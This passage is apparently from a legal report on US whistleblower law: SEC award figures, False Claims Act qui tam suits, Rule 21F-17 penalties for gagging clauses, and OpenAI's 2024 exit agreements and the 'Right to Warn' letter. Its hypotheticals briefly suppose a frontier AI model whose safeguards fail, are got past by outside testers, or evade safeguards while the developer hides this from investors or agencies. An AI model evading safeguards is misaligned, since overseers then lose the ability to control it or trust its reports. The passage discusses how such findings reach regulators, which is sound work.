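| 2025 | about $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | about $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (October to December 2025), according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, and advocates feared that it had become unwilling to pay. But a government shutdown took up 43 days of that quarter, nearly half of it, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). By Wang's count, the SEC had made awards to 27 people in fiscal 2026 by August 10. If that count was complete, more than half of the year's 65 recipients got their awards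 in its last seven weeks, so partial-year figures can be very misleading.

Wang's article also wrongly said that the average award had reached a historic low. It compared the typical award in 2026, which was under $500,000, with the averages of earlier years, and a few huge awards can raise an average well above the typical award. Three awards, of $50 million, $20 million and $7 million, made up nearly 90 percent of the money awarded in 2026 up to that point, and the average award was above $3 million, more than twice the 2025 average. The typical award may well have shrunk, but showing that would require comparing it with the typical awards of earlier years.

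Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, told Wang that large awards are the key to attracting senior executives and that the SEC's small awards and technical denials were "self-defeating." He may be right that an executive with a high salary and a career to lose needs a large incentive. But the SEC has less control over the size of awards than his criticism suggests. It cannot pay less than 10 percent, and when the presumption in favor of 30 percent does not apply, it cannot use the size of the sum as a reason to lower the percentage. It mainly controls which claims it accepts and which cases it brings.

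SEC enforcement actions fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The money ordered in those cases fell from $8.2 billion in 2024 to about $1.1 billion in 2026. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every 2026 case and the SEC had collected all the money, awards at the 30 percent maximum would have totaled only about $330 million.

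Awards will reflect this decline only gradually, because they come some time after the cases. The SEC paid $171 million in fiscal 2025, mostly for awards made in earlier years, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). The law firm, which represents whistleblowers, also reported that the SEC estimated its probable future awards at $218 million to $654 million, depending on the award percentages it chooses.

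The agency also has fewer people to read tips and process claims. Accounts of the cuts differ, and the SEC's annual report on the program gives no figure. Outten & Golden put the decline at 17 percent in fiscal 2025. The inspector general counted the equivalent of 3,950 full-time employees on March 31, 2026.

Refusing whistleblower awards can save the government money, although advocates argue that it saves taxpayers nothing because awards come from a fund that the SEC fills with sanctions. New sanctions stop going into the fund when it holds more than $300 million, and sanctions that do not go to the fund or to victims generally go to the Treasury. Refilling the fund after a large award therefore uses money that would generally have gone to the Treasury. The fund held $318.5 million at the end of fiscal 2025, and the law forbids the SEC to consider the balance when it sets an award.

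### Tips and awards

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025 and made awards to 48 people, or about one for every 560 tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the tips. Excluding those, the ratio is about one for every 310.

The ratio of awards to tips is a poor measure of how many tips were useful. The 2025 awards were for tips from earlier years. Some useful tips earn no award because they lead to sanctions below $1 million or arrive after the SEC has the information. Many tips do not come from insiders. Whistleblowers classified 55 percent of the 2025 tips as concerning market manipulation or fraud in the sale of securities, which outside investors can often notice. Only 11 percent, roughly 3,000, concerned companies' disclosures and finances, where an insider's knowledge is likely to help most.

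The ratio shows that an employee should not risk a career expecting an award. The SEC's decisions on claims are a somewhat better guide to the odds, since only people who believe their tip led to a successful case have reason to apply. In fiscal 2025 the SEC denied awards to 275 people, and about one in seven of those whose claims it decided succeeded. This rate probably understates the chances of an employee whose information clearly started an investigation, because some applicants had nothing to do with the case they were claiming on. The SEC permanently barred five people that year for repeatedly making such claims.

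None of these figures shows how many accurate warnings the SEC failed to act on. The SEC closed 1,095 matters without bringing a case in fiscal 2025, the first time it has disclosed such closures, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). That is more than twice the number of cases it filed. The total is not broken down by reason, and an investigation can end because the suspicion was wrong, the evidence was too weak or the staff had no time.

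### When an AI risk finding becomes a securities matter

An AI risk finding is a result, incident or internal judgement showing that an AI system may cause serious harm. Suppose a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, tells investors that its safety testing is sound, but its internal results show that the safeguards on its newest model often fail. An employee who ran the tests wants to tell the SEC.

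A company that misleads investors about the dangers of an AI model could violate securities law, although the SEC does not regulate AI safety and a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. The law forbids misleading investors about material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding whether to buy or sell. Failing safeguards could easily be material, since they might delay a release, drive away customers or bring lawsuits.

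After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing issued a press release assuring the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. An internal review had by then concluded that MCAS posed a safety problem, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. In 2022 the SEC charged Boeing with misleading investors about the aircraft's safety, and the company agreed to pay $200 million to settle without admitting or denying the charges. If a whistleblower's tip leads to a case of that size, the award is between $20 million and $60 million.

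The AI employee's case would be harder if the company had said less. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that leaving out a fact violates the SEC's main antifraud rule only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. An employee of a company that publishes detailed safety claims therefore has more to report than an employee of one that publishes nothing, although the second company may be less candid.

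The wording also matters. A company that says no test found a serious weakness is making a factual claim that a single document could disprove, while a company that calls its testing "sound" is giving an opinion. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about public offering documents, an honest opinion can still be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. But researchers may genuinely disagree about what a bad result means, as Boeing's engineers did, and the company would say that it had weighed the result and stood by its view.

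The SEC would also ask what the people who made the statement knew. An executive might have told investors that testing was sound without having seen the results. Fraud charges usually require intent or recklessness, but for some charges, including those against Boeing, negligence is enough. The most useful tip would contain the statement, the test results that contradict it, with their dates, and evidence of who had received them. Rule 21F-17 forbids the company from using a confidentiality agreement to stop the employee from sending these to the SEC.

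A safety researcher who tests models probably does not have compliance as a main duty, and so could claim an award. A colleague who checks whether the company is following its published safety policy might well fall under the exclusion and have to report internally, then wait 120 days. Danger to the public would not shorten the wait, because the exception for urgent cases covers only financial harm to the company or its investors.

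All this can apply to a private company. A startup that lies to the venture capitalists who buy its shares commits securities fraud, which is what the SEC accused the blood-testing company Theranos of in 2018. An employee's position still changes considerably when the company lists its shares on a stock exchange, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did on November 19, 2026.

A private company makes many of its claims to investors in confidential meetings and documents that a safety researcher may never see. A listed company must publish annual and quarterly reports that describe its main risks, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify them. Any employee can now compare what Anthropic tells investors with what they know from inside the company. Describing a risk as merely possible can be misleading if it has already happened. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay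 $100 million after the SEC accused it of presenting the misuse of users' data as a hypothetical risk when it knew a developer had already misused the data. An AI developer's warning to investors that its models "could" evade safeguards would raise the same kind of question if they had already done so.

The listing also changed employees' protection. Before it, an Anthropic employee who reported a concern about misleading investors to a manager but not to the SEC was in the same position as Somers, except that Sarbanes-Oxley generally did not apply. Sarbanes-Oxley now protects such a report if the employee reasonably believes that it concerns fraud on shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. Employees of Google and Meta already had this protection because those companies' shares were listed.

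A publicly listed company does not have to publish every AI risk finding. If it accurately tells investors that its safeguards fail in some tests, an employee alarmed by the results has no securities violation to report, even if the danger to the public is great.

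## Lawsuits on the government's behalf: the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act punishes people who cheat the federal government out of money. Unlike the SEC program, it lets a whistleblower, called the relator, start the lawsuit and continue it alone if the government declines to join. These are called qui tam suits, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for himself.

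Congress passed the Act in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union army, and strengthened the incentives for relators in 1986. The Act makes people liable if they knowingly submit a false claim for payment to the government, or knowingly use a false record or statement that matters to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and recklessness, so a relator does not have to prove that the company intended to defraud anyone.

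### How a suit proceeds

The relator files the complaint in federal court under seal, which keeps it secret even from the defendant, and gives the Justice Department a copy with a written account of the evidence. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and judges can extend it for good cause, sometimes for years. During this time the department investigates and decides whether to intervene, which means joining the case and taking charge of it.

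The seal lets investigators gather evidence before the company can react. This secrecy is less desirable when the fraud also endangers people. The relator can still report the danger to a safety agency, but talking publicly about the suit could get it dismissed.

Suppose a company sells a federal agency $10 million worth of body armor that it knows will not stop a bullet. The armor is worthless, so the government has lost $10 million. The court triples the loss and orders the company to pay $30 million, plus a penalty for each false invoice. If the Justice Department joined the case, the relator receives 15 to 25 percent of the $30 million, or $4.5 million to $7.5 million. If the relator won without the department, the share is 25 to 30 percent, or $7.5 million to $9 million, to make up for the extra work and the greater risk of losing. The government keeps the rest whether or not the department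 joined.

The government's loss can be much smaller than the price it paid. If the armor stopped most bullets and was worth $6 million, the government lost only $4 million, and the company owes three times that, $12 million, plus penalties.

The Act also gives companies a reason to confess. Under the U.S. Code (2020), a court can reduce the damages if the company tells investigators everything it knows within 30 days of first learning of the violation. The court must still charge at least double the loss, so the discount in the original example could be worth $10 million. To qualify, the company must cooperate fully and come forward before anyone has sued and before it knows of an investigation. Because a qui tam suit begins in secret, managers cannot tell whether an employee has already filed one, which gives them a reason to report quickly.

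Not everyone with evidence can be a relator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam*, the first-to-file rule stops copycat suits over the same fraud, and another rule bars suits over allegations that have already appeared in the press, a federal report or certain federal hearings. The second rule makes an exception for an "original source," which generally means someone who told the government before the allegations became public or who has independent knowledge that adds something important.

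The first-to-file rule makes it risky to raise a problem internally first. Employees who do so under the SEC program keep their place in line if they go to the agency within 120 days, but under the False Claims Act an engineer who spends those months trying to persuade managers can lose the whole reward to a colleague who went straight to a lawyer. The Act is more generous than the SEC program in having no general exclusion for compliance staff and auditors.

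### How much the suits recover

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, the most in any year, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The government opened 401 investigations of its own. Settlements and judgments came to more than $6.8 billion, also a record, and qui tam suits accounted for over $5.3 billion of that. Health care made up more than $5.7 billion of the total, because the government pays so many medical bills.

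Some of the $5.3 billion may never be paid. Relators won $2.29 billion of it in cases the government had declined, according to the TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*. Most of that sum comes from two judgments that the defendants have appealed, $1.6 billion against the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Janssen and $290 million against CVS Caremark. The other declined cases brought in about $400 million. That year, relators received about $330 million in total, more than five times what the SEC awarded its whistleblowers.

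Nearly all the growth behind the record number of suits was in cases outside health care and defense. The TAF Coalition, which supports whistleblowers, wrote that the Justice Department seems to attribute this growth to "data miners" who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud, so the record does not mean that more insiders are coming forward. Data miners can notice that a clinic billed for more than 24 hours in a day, but they will not find a test result that a company kept to itself.

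### When deceiving a regulator becomes a false claim

The simplest false claim is a bill for something the seller never delivered. A claim can also be false because the seller misstated its compliance with a rule, which lawyers call false certification. For example, a contractor might sign a statement that it did every test the contract requires when it skipped some. Cases are harder when the company signs no such statement and sends a bill without mentioning that it broke a rule.

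The Supreme Court addressed that situation in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A teenage girl in Massachusetts had died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her parents discovered that only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed, and they brought a qui tam suit because Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, had paid for her care. The clinic's bills used codes for particular kinds of therapy and staff. The Court ruled unanimously that such a bill can be a false claim if it describes the service specifically and what it omits makes that description a misleading half-truth.

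The omission must also be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. The Court called this test demanding. A relator cannot meet it just by showing that the government had the right to refuse payment, or that the contract makes compliance a condition of payment, although such a condition counts in the relator's favor. In the Court's example, a health care contract requires American-made staplers. If the government routinely pays contractors it knows are using foreign ones, the requirement is not material. More generally, if the government knows that a company broke a rule and pays in full anyway, that is very strong evidence that the rule is not material.

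A company that deceives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a drug has not yet made a false claim, since the FDA does not buy the drug. But Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, may then pay for it because the FDA approved it. Courts disagree about whether a relator can sue over those payments when the FDA has not withdrawn its approval.

In *D'Agostino v. ev3* (2016), a former salesman alleged that a medical device company had misled the FDA to win approval for Onyx, a liquid that doctors inject to seal off abnormal blood vessels in the brain. The federal appeals court in Boston rejected the claim. The FDA had known about the allegations for years without withdrawing its approval, so the court thought the salesman could not show that the alleged lies had caused the government to pay. The court also did not want a jury to undo an approval that the FDA saw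 no reason to revoke.

In *Campie v. Gilead* (2017), two former employees alleged that Gilead had made HIV drugs with an ingredient from a Chinese plant that the FDA had not approved, and had concealed this. The appeals court in San Francisco let the suit continue. It reasoned that Gilead should not be able to defend itself with an approval it might have obtained by fraud, and that the FDA may have had other reasons to leave a drug on the market. Gilead had also stopped using the plant, so the government's later payments were weak evidence of whether it would have paid for the earlier drugs had it known.

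The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the *D'Agostino* court considered a device that the FDA had approved and still stood by, while the Gilead employees alleged that the government had paid for drugs that differed from the ones the FDA had approved. But the courts did disagree about what an agency's inaction means. If it counts heavily against the relator, a regulator that is short of staff, or reluctant to take a medicine away from patients, ends up protecting the company that deceived it. If it counts for little, jurors may have to guess what agency scientists would have done had they known the truth. The San Francisco court's view seems better suited to enforcing candor, at least where it is unclear how much the agency knew.

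The government told the Supreme Court that the appeals court had been right to let the Gilead employees' suit continue. But it said it intended to have the suit dismissed, partly because the two sides would demand large numbers of FDA documents. A judge dismissed the suit in 2020 at the government's request.

### The government's power to end a suit

In *Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government can step into a case it earlier declined and ask the judge to dismiss it over the relator's objection. The Court said judges should grant these requests in all but the most exceptional cases.

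On November 13, 2026, the appeals court in New Orleans applied that ruling to a suit about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Brook Jackson had worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran three of the sites where Pfizer tested the vaccine. She told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, and then told the FDA. Ventavia dismissed her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit." Her suit alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA fabricated or manipulated data, and that the agency would not otherwise have authorized the vaccine, which the government then bought.

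The government declined to join, but later stepped in to end the suit. It argued that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden the FDA with demands for evidence. Willett (2026), in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson*, wrote for the court that the trial judge had been entitled to agree, which does not establish whether the data were sound. Under the ruling, when a relator accuses a company of deceiving an agency, the government can end the case because it stands by the agency's decision. That may be reasonable if the agency has looked into the allegations and found nothing, but the same power would be available to an agency that did not want anyone to examine its mistakes.

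Jackson also lost her retaliation claim. The Act protects employees who try to stop false claims, and entitles those who win a retaliation claim to reinstatement and twice their lost pay. The trial judge found that Jackson had not adequately alleged that she had done anything the Act protects or that Ventavia had known of it, and the appeals court upheld this dismissal too. Employees who complain about unsafe or careless work may therefore need to say that the company is cheating the government, even if they don't think of the problem that way.

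Dismissals at the government's request are becoming more common. Senator Chuck Grassley, who wrote the 1986 amendments, said there were about 25 in 2025, compared with an average of about six a year under the previous administration, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Rewrites the Rules on Whistleblower Suits* (2026). On September 18, 2026, the Justice Department told its lawyers to consider dismissal whenever they decline a case, and to keep reconsidering it as the case goes on. Paul Perkins, who helped oversee the change before leaving the department, expects the department to use its dismissal power more aggressively and said defendants now have an opportunity to ask for dismissal, according to Claims Journal's *Ex-DOJ Official Sees More False Claims Act Cases Getting Tossed* (2026).

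Twenty-five dismissals are few compared with 1,297 new suits, and some of the dismissed suits surely deserved it. Still, a relator who wants to continue a suit alone now has to worry about the government's lawyers as well as the company's.

### The constitutional challenge

Some judges think relators should not be able to sue for the government. Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the President, and on this view a lawsuit to punish fraud against the United States is an exercise of that power. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in his *Polansky* dissent that there were "substantial arguments" against qui tam suits, and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett said the Court should consider the question in a suitable case.

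In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer and related companies for allegedly giving Medicare false diagnosis codes so that it would pay them more. The government declined to join. The defendants later argued that her suit violated three parts of Article II, and in September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed it under one of them, the Appointments Clause, which sets out how the government must appoint its officers. An officer is someone who exercises significant legal authority and holds a continuing position. Mizelle reasoned that relators are officers because they enforce federal law much as a government prosecutor does, and because an "office of relator" exists whether or not anyone fills it. Since nobody had appointed Zafirov, Mizelle concluded that she could not sue.

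The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, reversed this decision on September 1, 2026. The opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), compares relators to a surgeon in an 1879 case who examined applicants for government pensions. The surgeon worked only when an applicant turned up and earned a fee for each examination, and the Supreme Court held that he was not an officer. A relator also serves for a single case, has no salary, and receives money only if the case succeeds. If a relator drops out, only the government can take over. The Eleventh Circuit concluded that relators do not hold a continuing position, so it did not have to decide whether they exercise significant authority.

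The ruling removed the only decision that had struck down qui tam suits, but it did not settle the matter. The court sent the defendants' other two arguments back to the trial court:

- Under the Vesting Clause, executive power belongs to the President alone. The defendants say that relators use this power when they sue in the government's name, even if they are not officers.
- Under the Take Care Clause, the President must see that the laws are faithfully executed. The defendants say that the President cannot do so without enough control over the people who bring these suits.

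Mizelle has already written that relators exercise core executive power, so these arguments may appeal to her. Defenders of the Act reply that early Congresses passed qui tam laws, which suggests that the people who wrote the Constitution saw nothing wrong with them, and that the government keeps a good deal of control. It can take over a case or end it, and a relator cannot drop one without the Attorney General's written consent. The more readily the government dismisses suits, the easier the Act is to defend under the Take Care Clause, but a suit that the government can easily stop is a weaker check on an agency that would rather not hear about a problem.

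Other courts are also hearing challenges. The Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, heard Janssen's appeal in March 2026 and then appointed a mediator, and the case was still pending in October, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). A settlement would leave the constitutional question undecided there. The jury's verdict in that case was the largest ever under the Act, and the government had declined to join the suit.

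The Fifth Circuit, which decided Jackson's case, upheld qui tam suits in 2001, but two of its judges have since called for reconsidering the question. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge* (2026) identifies a pending Fifth Circuit appeal that raises the issue, *Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas*. In January 2026, the Sixth Circuit refused to reopen its 1994 decision in favor of relators. No appeals court has ruled against relators on this issue, so there is not yet a conflict for the Supreme Court to resolve. However, the Court can accept a case with four votes, and three justices have already shown interest.

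If the challengers won, the Justice Department could still sue companies for fraud, and Congress could still pay people for tips. But relators would lose the right to continue a suit when the department declined to take it over, so the Act would work much more like the SEC program.

### An AI developer as a government contractor

Suppose a frontier AI developer sells a federal agency a year's use of a model for $10 million. The developer's written offer says that outside testers tried to get around the model's safeguards and failed. In fact, several succeeded, and an employee who read their reports wants to bring a qui tam suit.

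The employee could probably prove that the statement was false, because the testers' reports contradict it. As with statements to investors, a vague word such as "rigorous" would be harder to disprove. It would help to prove knowledge if emails showed that the people who prepared the offer had received the reports, or if there was evidence that they had deliberately avoided reading them. The employee would also have to connect the false statement to a request for payment. Courts require relators to describe the fraud in detail, and some want an example of a false bill, which a safety researcher may never have seen.

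Materiality is likely to be the hardest element to prove. The employee's case is strongest if the contract required the tests, or if the agency asked about them before signing. The developer would point out that agencies often buy software with known weaknesses, and its argument would be stronger if the agency learned the truth and kept paying. The employee could answer, as the court did in Gilead's case, that the agency may have had other reasons to continue, such as having no replacement ready. Payments made after the developer repaired the safeguards would prove little about materiality.

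The terms agencies put in their contracts therefore matter a great deal. PubKGroup's *False Claims Act Insights* reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed a "sweeping" AI clause and extended the comment period after the industry objected. The more facts about testing such a clause requires a developer to certify, the more statements an employee could show to be false. Much federal advice on AI safety is voluntary guidance, which is a weaker basis for a suit. Under the policy changes of September 2026, Justice Department lawyers may not treat informal guidance as creating legal duties that are not already in a statute or regulation. An agency can avoid this problem by writing the guidance into its contracts.

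Cybersecurity cases offer the closest precedent. By early 2026 the Justice Department had settled 15 cases over allegations that contractors failed to meet security requirements or made false statements about their security. *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (Smoak, 2026) reports that in another case, started by a whistleblower, the two companies agreed to pay $13 million over security requirements in contracts with the Army, NASA and the Missile Defense Agency. Like the safety of an AI model, the security of a contractor's computers is hard for a customer to check from outside. But the government had written detailed security rules into its contracts, which it has rarely done for AI safety.

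Even a winning suit might pay little. If the model did the agency's work well all year, the government may have lost almost nothing, however dangerous the weakness was. The court would still impose a penalty for each false invoice, currently between about $14,000 and $29,000. With twelve monthly invoices, the developer would owe less than $350,000, and the employee's share would be at most about $100,000. The employee would argue that the whole price was a loss because the agency would never have signed the contract had it known the truth. Courts have sometimes accepted this argument, notably for research grants, where the government receives nothing it can use. If the court agreed, three times $10 million would again be at stake. Neither calculation includes harm to the public.

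The Act does not apply when no federal money is involved. Volkswagen deceived the EPA for years to get certificates for its diesel cars, but private drivers bought most of them. At most, a relator could have sued over the cars bought with federal money. Most people and companies that use AI models also pay for them with their own money, so a developer that misled a regulator about one of those models would not have made a false claim under the Act.

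Relators have tried to get around this limit by using the Act's ban on knowingly avoiding payment of money owed to the government, such as customs duties. Jeffrey Simoneaux, who worked at a DuPont chemical plant in Louisiana, alleged that the company had avoided fines by failing to report gas leaks to the EPA as the law required. In *Simoneaux v. DuPont* (2016), the Fifth Circuit rejected the claim because a fine that nobody has imposed is not yet a debt. A frontier AI developer that hid an AI risk finding from a regulator could raise the same defense.

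Selling to the government does not make every lie a false claim either. If the developer lied about its tests of a model the agency had not bought, the employee would have trouble showing that the lie influenced the payment. And if the contract did not ask about safety testing and the developer did not mention it, there might be no false statement to sue over, even if the developer knew that the model it sold was dangerous.

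## Agreements that silence employees: the 2024 OpenAI complaint to the SEC

Awards, qui tam suits and protection from retaliation help only employees who are willing to speak. A company can discourage employees from speaking through terms in their employment contract or in the agreement they must sign to collect severance pay. In 2024 one or more whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI had done this. They relied mainly on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 to carry out Section 21F.

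### What the rule forbids

The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, begins, "No person may take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Its one example is enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. It exempts agreements that protect information from a lawyer's work for a client, so a company's own lawyers usually still have to keep its confidences.

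A second paragraph lets SEC staff talk with an employee who has approached them, without the consent of the company's lawyers. Many SEC investigators are lawyers, and professional rules often prevent lawyers from dealing directly with people at an organization that has its own lawyer. Without this paragraph, a company could try to insist that its counsel sit in on the conversation.

Enforcing a restrictive clause is only one example of impeding, so the SEC also counts writing the clause and having someone sign it. It does not have to find anyone who kept quiet because of the clause. The practical reason is that an employee who reads the clause and decides not to call the SEC leaves no evidence of that decision. If the agency had to find such a person before it could act, the most effective clauses would be the hardest to punish.

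Companies can fairly object that they may end up paying for a sentence nobody noticed. But all of them have settled instead of arguing this in court, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), so no judge has decided whether the wording in these contracts really stops people from coming forward. The lawyer Keith Paul Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, also doubted that the SEC's power reaches as far as the rule's opening words.

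A company could reasonably argue in court that the SEC lacked the authority to write the rule, because Section 21F bans retaliation and creates awards but does not mention contracts that discourage reports. The SEC wrote the rule under its general power to implement the section, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The SEC would reply that awards and protection do little if employers can have employees give them up by contract. Most companies have had no reason to litigate the question, because the penalty was probably smaller than the legal bill would have been.

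### Trade secrets and the SEC

The rule allows ordinary confidentiality terms, so an AI developer can forbid its engineers to give code to a competitor, publish its training methods or show internal documents to a journalist. A clause can violate the rule if it also restricts what they tell the SEC.

Suppose the developer's contract forbids employees to disclose "non-public information about our models to any third party." Third parties include SEC investigators as well as competitors. The developer can fix the clause by adding that employees may report possible violations of law to government agencies without asking or telling the company. The engineering company KBR added similar language after the first case under the rule.

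A partial exemption may not be enough. J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm let clients who had signed its settlement agreements answer questions from the SEC. But according to Debevoise's *SEC Brings Whistleblower Action Over Retail Client Agreements* (2024), the agreement did not expressly permit them to report voluntarily. Someone who may only answer questions can help with an existing investigation but cannot alert the agency to a problem it doesn't know about.

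The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who give a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It covers more officials than the SEC's rule, but it protects only against trade-secret claims. It does not stop a company from using other contract terms, such as one that lets it cancel a former employee's shares.

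### What companies have paid

| Company | Date | What the agreements did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | April 2015 | Required approval from the legal department before witnesses discussed internal investigations with outsiders | $130,000 |
| Monolith Resources | September 2023 | Made departing employees give up awards | $225,000 |
| J.P. Morgan Securities | January 2024 | Let clients answer the SEC but not contact it first | $18 million |
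| Seven listed companies | September 2024 | Made employees or consultants give up awards | $19,500 to $1,386,000 each |
| Two Sigma | January 2025 | Made departing employees state that they had filed no complaint | Part of a $90 million settlement |
| Foot Locker | May 2026 | Made departing employees give up awards | $148,000 |

KBR's form warned that witnesses could lose their jobs if they talked without approval. The SEC (2015) knew of no case where KBR had kept an employee from reporting a violation, but it still found that the form broke the rule because some of the internal investigations concerned possible securities violations.

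The rule also applies to private companies, such as Monolith, an energy and technology company in Nebraska. Its agreements said departing employees could take part in government investigations but not collect money from them, according to National Law Review's *SEC Levies Six Figure Fine Against Private Company*. The SEC (2023) took into account that Monolith had told former employees in writing that the agreements did not limit their right to an award.

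The J.P. Morgan case involved customers and a far larger penalty, $18 million. From 2020 to 2023, when the firm paid a customer more than $1,000, it regularly asked the customer to keep the payment and all the underlying facts secret. Hundreds signed agreements to do so, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024).

The seven companies that settled in September 2024 paid more than $3 million in total. The SEC did not find that any of them had tried to enforce the terms, according to Ballard Spahr's *SEC Announces Settlements with Seven Public Companies for Violations of Exchange Act* (2024). Acadia Healthcare paid the most. Its agreements made employees give up either their right to complain to the SEC or the award they might get for doing so, according to NYU's database of SEC cases. Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement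 actions against seven companies* noted that the SEC objected to the award waivers even though the agreements expressly allowed people to file a charge with a government agency.

Award waivers are the hardest clauses to fit into the rule's wording, because an employee who signs one can still call the SEC. The SEC argues that Congress offered awards because reporting is risky, so a company that removes the award leaves the employee with only the risk. That is a sound account of why people report, but a court might decide that making a call less rewarding does not impede it. Some companies may also have used these waivers innocently. Employees can lawfully give up money from a later discrimination charge before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and Foot Locker's clause listed that agency and the SEC in the same sentence.

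The SEC has brought very few such cases since the start of 2025. Its $90 million settlement with the investment firm Two Sigma in January 2025 also covered failures to fix known flaws in the firm's investment models, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments* (2025) describes. The next settlement, with Foot Locker, came 16 months later and was the first under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). The SEC does not appear to have announced another since.

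Part of the gap reflects the wider fall in SEC enforcement. The SEC brought 201 actions in the six months ending March 2025 and 67 in the same months a year later, according to *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* (Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller, 2026).

The Foot Locker order shows that the current SEC accepts the broad reading of the rule. About 148 departing employees, from senior executives to supply-chain staff, had signed the waiver between 2020 and 2024. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the agency knew of no attempt to enforce the waiver and of nobody who had declined to talk to its staff. Foot Locker had begun removing the clause before the SEC contacted the company. The penalty was $1,000 per agreement, which Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) called a significant decrease from many earlier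 penalties.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, the news site Vox reported on the contract that OpenAI gave to departing employees. The contract forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted that week. They also broke the agreement if they admitted it existed. Employees who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that stake was worth far more than their savings.

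Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had left the month before and refused to sign. He had come to doubt that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do anything a human can. His equity was worth nearly $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's net worth by his own estimate. He said he wanted to remain free to criticize the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say.

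Although Kokotajlo refused to sign, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when it is based on public facts, while a confidentiality clause forbids revealing what the company keeps secret. He could therefore call OpenAI reckless, but he could not publish an internal test result to prove it.

The day after the Vox report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, as Getahun reported for Business Insider. On May 22 Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. In April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers for the company that holds OpenAI's equity, and they gave that company sweeping power over employees' stakes, according to Business Insider.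 Gizmodo took this to suggest that he did know. His signature proves that he approved the papers, but he may not have read every clause.

The leaked documents also showed that OpenAI pressed people to sign by setting deadlines, and that it could exclude those who refused from its share sales. Because OpenAI was private, those sales were the main way for employees to turn their equity into cash, so exclusion could do them serious financial harm even if the company never canceled their equity.

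Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity, dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the ones they had signed, except where the promise was mutual. Press reports, leaked documents and one well-publicized refusal to sign prompted these changes, without an order from any agency. Employees were still bound by the confidentiality obligations they had accepted on joining.

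### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that Kokotajlo helped organize. They asked AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to let employees raise these concerns publicly, provided they protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

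The signers argued that existing whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws deal with illegal conduct and many of the dangers that worried the signers were not yet regulated. Rule 21F-17 is also limited to reports of possible illegal conduct.

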